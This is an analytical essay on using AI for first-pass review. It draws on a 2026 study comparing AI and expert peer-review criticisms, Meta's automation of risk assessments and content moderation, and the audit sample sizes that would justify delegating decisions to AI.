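AI can take over the first review only if its judgments are good enough to stand without a person checking each one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI criticism with that of experts. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each of which could search a paper's supplementary files and code and make up to five criticisms. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

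| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models' scores were not significantly different from that reviewer's. The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but focused less on trivial points.

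The five-criticism limit may have helped the models, because they could leave out their weaker points. The best-rated humans wrote longer reviews and made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did (544 compared with 259). The three models together raised only about 59% of the human criticisms that passed, so a journal that replaced its human reviewers with all three would have lost the rest. But about a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had made, and nearly half of those passed. The results therefore support adding AI to human reviewers much more strongly than they support replacing the humans.

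All three companies have since released stronger models, so error rates are probably lower now. But an office that delegates approvals mainly needs to know how many bad cases the AI would approve, which can't be determined from the quality of its criticisms.

Research on literature screening, where AI sorts published studies into relevant and irrelevant, does measure how many relevant studies the AI misses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* describes two models that found 67.5% and 80% of the relevant studies. The researchers considered this too few to let either model exclude studies by itself. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* describes a tool built on GPT-4 that found 99.2% of the relevant studies.

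That difference would matter a great deal to the example office if it used AI to separate heavy cases from light ones. A system that recognised 80% of heavy cases would mislabel eight of the 40 each week as light, while one that recognised 99.2% would mislabel about one every three weeks. But the more sensitive tool also kept 16% of the irrelevant studies. At that rate, reviewers would spend 26 hours a week on about ten light cases they didn't need to see. An office should ask for both error rates before it relies on a sorting system, because a supplier can improve either one by making the other worse.

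### What Meta has automated

In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025) used internal documents to report, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features and product changes. A product team would complete a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

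Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most engineers aren't privacy experts and that self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that assessing a product's risk requires knowing the social setting in which people will use it, as well as how it works. The plan also depended on busy product teams recognising when they needed a human reviewer, as a hospital ethics committee depends on clinicians to refer hard cases.

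In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for Meta's products, said technology could now handle routine work, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported cuts at more than 100.

Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that by March 2026, AI was doing a first pass in most cases at Meta while experts double-checked for accuracy. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and wants manual work to be the fallback. Protti writes that the new process finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but gives no error rate, number of audits or number of overturned decisions. It isn't clear whether experts check every case or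 only a sample, so an outsider can't tell whether AI is preparing cases for experts or deciding some itself. If Meta automated 90% of 30,000 reviews and audited one in ten of those, its staff would do 2,700 audits a year. Publishing the actual number of audits, and how often they changed the decision, would answer much of the criticism.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The company says it lets AI take the lead only after a model has consistently outperformed existing methods, and that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) summarises news reports from June that AI had replaced about half of human moderation on Facebook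 and Instagram, and that Meta aimed to replace more than 90% by late 2026.

The available error figures can't show how well the shift to AI review has gone. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content posted in a quarter, which could be as many as 200 million removals if users made 200 billion posts. A moderator error rate would instead be the share of removals that were wrongful. Meta's summary doesn't include that rate or the number of users who appealed successfully. The figures also end in 2025, before most of the shift to AI. The reported quarter included a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, a larger increase than any single tired moderator could cause.

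### Blind spots, skill and responsibility

If the AI that checks a case resembles the AI that produced it, both may overlook the same fault. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found some evidence that AI reviewers make similar criticisms. Criticisms from two models from rival companies matched about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of faults would together miss 9% if their misses were independent, but 30% if they always missed the same ones.

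The researchers measured overlap in what reviewers raised, not in what they missed, and they didn't test AI on AI-written work. Still, a second model is clearly a poor substitute for a second person. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI did little harm, since human and AI criticisms matched only about 5% of the time. An office that uses AI for the first review should therefore keep people among its reviewers, and its auditors should examine a case before reading the AI's reasons, or they may miss the same problems it did.

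Auditors may also lose their skill through lack of practice. In the example office, ten reviewers share six audits a week, so each does less than one on average. They can still practise on the heavy cases under delegation, but have almost nothing to practise on under replacement. Auditors must also stay motivated, and a theoretical analysis by Bastani and Cachon, cited by Qi and Wang, suggests that vigilance becomes harder to reward as AI becomes more reliable.

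One remedy is to have people review a random tenth of the heavy cases without AI preparation. This would add only 8 hours a week to the example office's workload, and it would also test whether preparation had reduced scrutiny. If reviewers working alone required changes in 30% of cases and those with prepared files in only 20%, a year of results would usually be enough to detect the difference, but a single quarter usually wouldn't.

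Responsibility is harder to preserve. ICML made reviewers answerable for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. Of those who used AI, 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim, so about one in six had submitted something they wouldn't fully defend. When AI makes the decisions, nobody signs the individual ones. A named person should therefore be responsible for the choice to let AI decide each type of case, see the audit results, and be able to reverse that choice. Replacing human reviewers would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems.

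### Compared with an overloaded human

Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that the realistic alternative is often a tired person with too many cases. Even expert reviewers can be very unreliable. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that the organisers had planted. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two tests at another conference, NeurIPS, in which separate committees judged the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

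AI review could improve results even when the AI is worse than the people it relieves. Suppose ten of the example office's 100 weekly cases have a serious fault, eight of them heavy cases and two light. Reviewers who spend only 2.5 hours on each case might catch 60%, or six faults. If AI takes the light cases and catches half of their faults, it finds one. The reviewers then have almost 6 hours for each heavy case, and if they catch 80% of the faults in those, the total rises to 7.4.

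These rates are invented, but they show that the benefit would come from reviewers catching more of the faults in heavy cases. If they still caught only 60% of those faults, the total would be 5.8, slightly worse than before. A company that cuts reviewers because AI does the first review gives up the hours that would have made it safer.

Comparing AI with overloaded human reviewers has limits. A company that could afford more reviewers can't treat the performance of an understaffed team as the standard. AI errors can also be more correlated than human errors, so one mistake may affect every similar case at once. Developers who can resubmit a proposal without limit may eventually learn what gets past a particular model. An office should therefore look at the largest group of related errors an AI makes, as well as its average error rate.

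### Evidence that would justify each job

Preparation needs the least evidence because a person still examines every case. The example office could begin once a trial showed that prepared files saved time, and continue as long as reviewers didn't find faults at a higher rate in the tenth of heavy cases they handled without prepared files than in the rest. If they did, they would need more time with the original documents, even if that took up all the time saved.

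Delegation needs a trial in which AI and human reviewers decide the same cases independently. If people fully reviewed 300 light cases that the AI would have approved and found no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults in such cases would probably be below 1%. These reviews would take 800 hours, or about 62 a week for a quarter. If heavy cases took 4 hours each and the other light cases waited or took no review time, utilisation would be 0.89 during the trial, so the office might have to borrow reviewers. Even a 1% rate could mean about 31 faulty approvals a year, and the company has to decide whether that is acceptable for the kinds of fault involved.

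After the trial, the office could audit one light case in ten. Three months without a serious fault would show only that the rate of serious faults was probably below 4%, and a full year without one would lower that limit to about 1%. This is enough to confirm a good trial result but too slow to detect a sudden change. The office should return to a higher audit rate whenever the supplier updates the model or a new type of case appears, and stop delegating a type of case if audits show an unacceptable error rate.

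Replacement is much harder to justify for heavy cases. If a missed fault could be so severe that the office wanted such misses in fewer than 0.1% of AI-approved cases, people would have to review about 3,000 of those cases without finding a serious fault. At 40 heavy cases a week, the cases would take at least 75 weeks to arrive and 18,000 hours to review, and the supplier would probably have changed the model before the trial ended. High-volume work is easier to check. A platform that audited 3,000 moderation decisions at one minute each would need only 50 hours, so it could repeat the test after every major update and publish the results.
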